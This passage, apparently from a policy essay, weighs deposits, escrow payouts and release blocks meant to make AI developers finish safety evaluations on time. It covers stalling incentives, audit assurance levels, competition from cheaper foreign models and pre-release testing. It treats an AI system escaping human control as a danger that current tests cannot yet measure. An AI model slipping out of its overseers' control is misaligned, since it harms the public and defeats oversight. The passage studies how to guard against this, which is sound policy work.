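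Without an extension, a developer that delivered on day 120 would lose $111 million from the deposit and $440 million from the block, or $551 million in total. Under the earlier assumptions, a 30-day delay is worth about $555 million to a developer that sees a 50 percent chance of a bad result, so it would roughly break even by waiting. A developer that sees a 10 percent chance would lose heavily.

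A developer that was certain of a bad result would still come out ahead by stalling for the full 90 days, because it would lose about $2 billion but keep sales worth $3.3 billion. The lapse on day 180 would end the delay, but by then the public would have used a dangerous model for six months. A duty to give the evaluator interim results on day 45 might do more to prevent this than a larger deposit, because the evaluator would then know about the problem too.

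This arrangement would remove several of the decisions that failed in other cases. Nobody would have to sue for the money, and an attorney general's promise not to enforce the law, like the one Bondi gave TikTok's hosts, would not stop the escrow agent from paying. The block is less secure, since a developer could release the new model anyway if it decided that doing so was worth losing the rest of the deposit. Only a court or regulator could then take the model off the market. Congress could still suspend the whole arrangement by passing a new law.

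### The case against any binding deadline

The tests may not be good enough to justify a binding deadline. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance for AI audits. The lowest matches the best of current practice, and the two highest are not yet technically or organisationally feasible. An auditor could rule out serious deception by the company only at the top level. Loss of control, the danger in the example, has no accepted measure. A binding date for such a test could produce a timely report that proves very little, which the developer then advertises as a clean result. This is a good reason to begin with dangers that evaluators can measure better, such as help with cyberattacks, and to give the loss-of-control test a date on the registry with no money at stake.

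People also lose out when a model is delayed or withdrawn. Anthropic's Mythos helped Mozilla fix 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox, and about 50 organisations used it to find more than 10,000 serious flaws in all, according to R&D World. A 22-day wait for a model like that would leave some of those flaws unfixed for longer. But these organisations had access through a restricted programme, not a general release, so a block that exempted vetted defenders would have preserved most of that benefit.

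Foreign competition is harder to address. In June, the Chinese developer DeepSeek charged $0.87 per million output tokens, the chunks of text that models produce, for its V4-Pro model, while OpenAI charged $30 for GPT-5.5. Customers who lose an American model therefore have a cheap substitute that may not have been tested to the same standard. A 22-day block also takes up almost half of a 49-day release cycle. The law could apply to every model sold in the country, including foreign ones, but it could not recall weights that people had already downloaded. Of the penalties, the deposit harms competitiveness least because it lets a late developer keep releasing models.

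The most serious objection, from people who want more safety, is that if a test matters enough to justify a $333 million deposit, perhaps the developer should finish it before release. As with Japan's bar on shipping Akuugo, the delay itself would cost the developer sales, and no users would yet be pressing officials for a reprieve. A promise backed by a deposit could also make early release look respectable, much as Japan's expiry dates may have encouraged officials to approve weak products.

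Requiring a 90-day test before release would delay each model by 90 days, but new models could still come out as often as before, provided that evaluators could handle the load. A developer that finished a model every 49 days would have about two in testing at any time and could still release one every 49 days. It could also use untested models inside the company, which carries some of the risk of losing control of them, so the law would need to cover internal use as well.

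Testing before release is the better rule for dangers that could cause irreversible harm within 90 days, and loss of control may be one of them. Deferring an evaluation is easier to defend when it depends on evidence that exists only after release, such as patterns of misuse.
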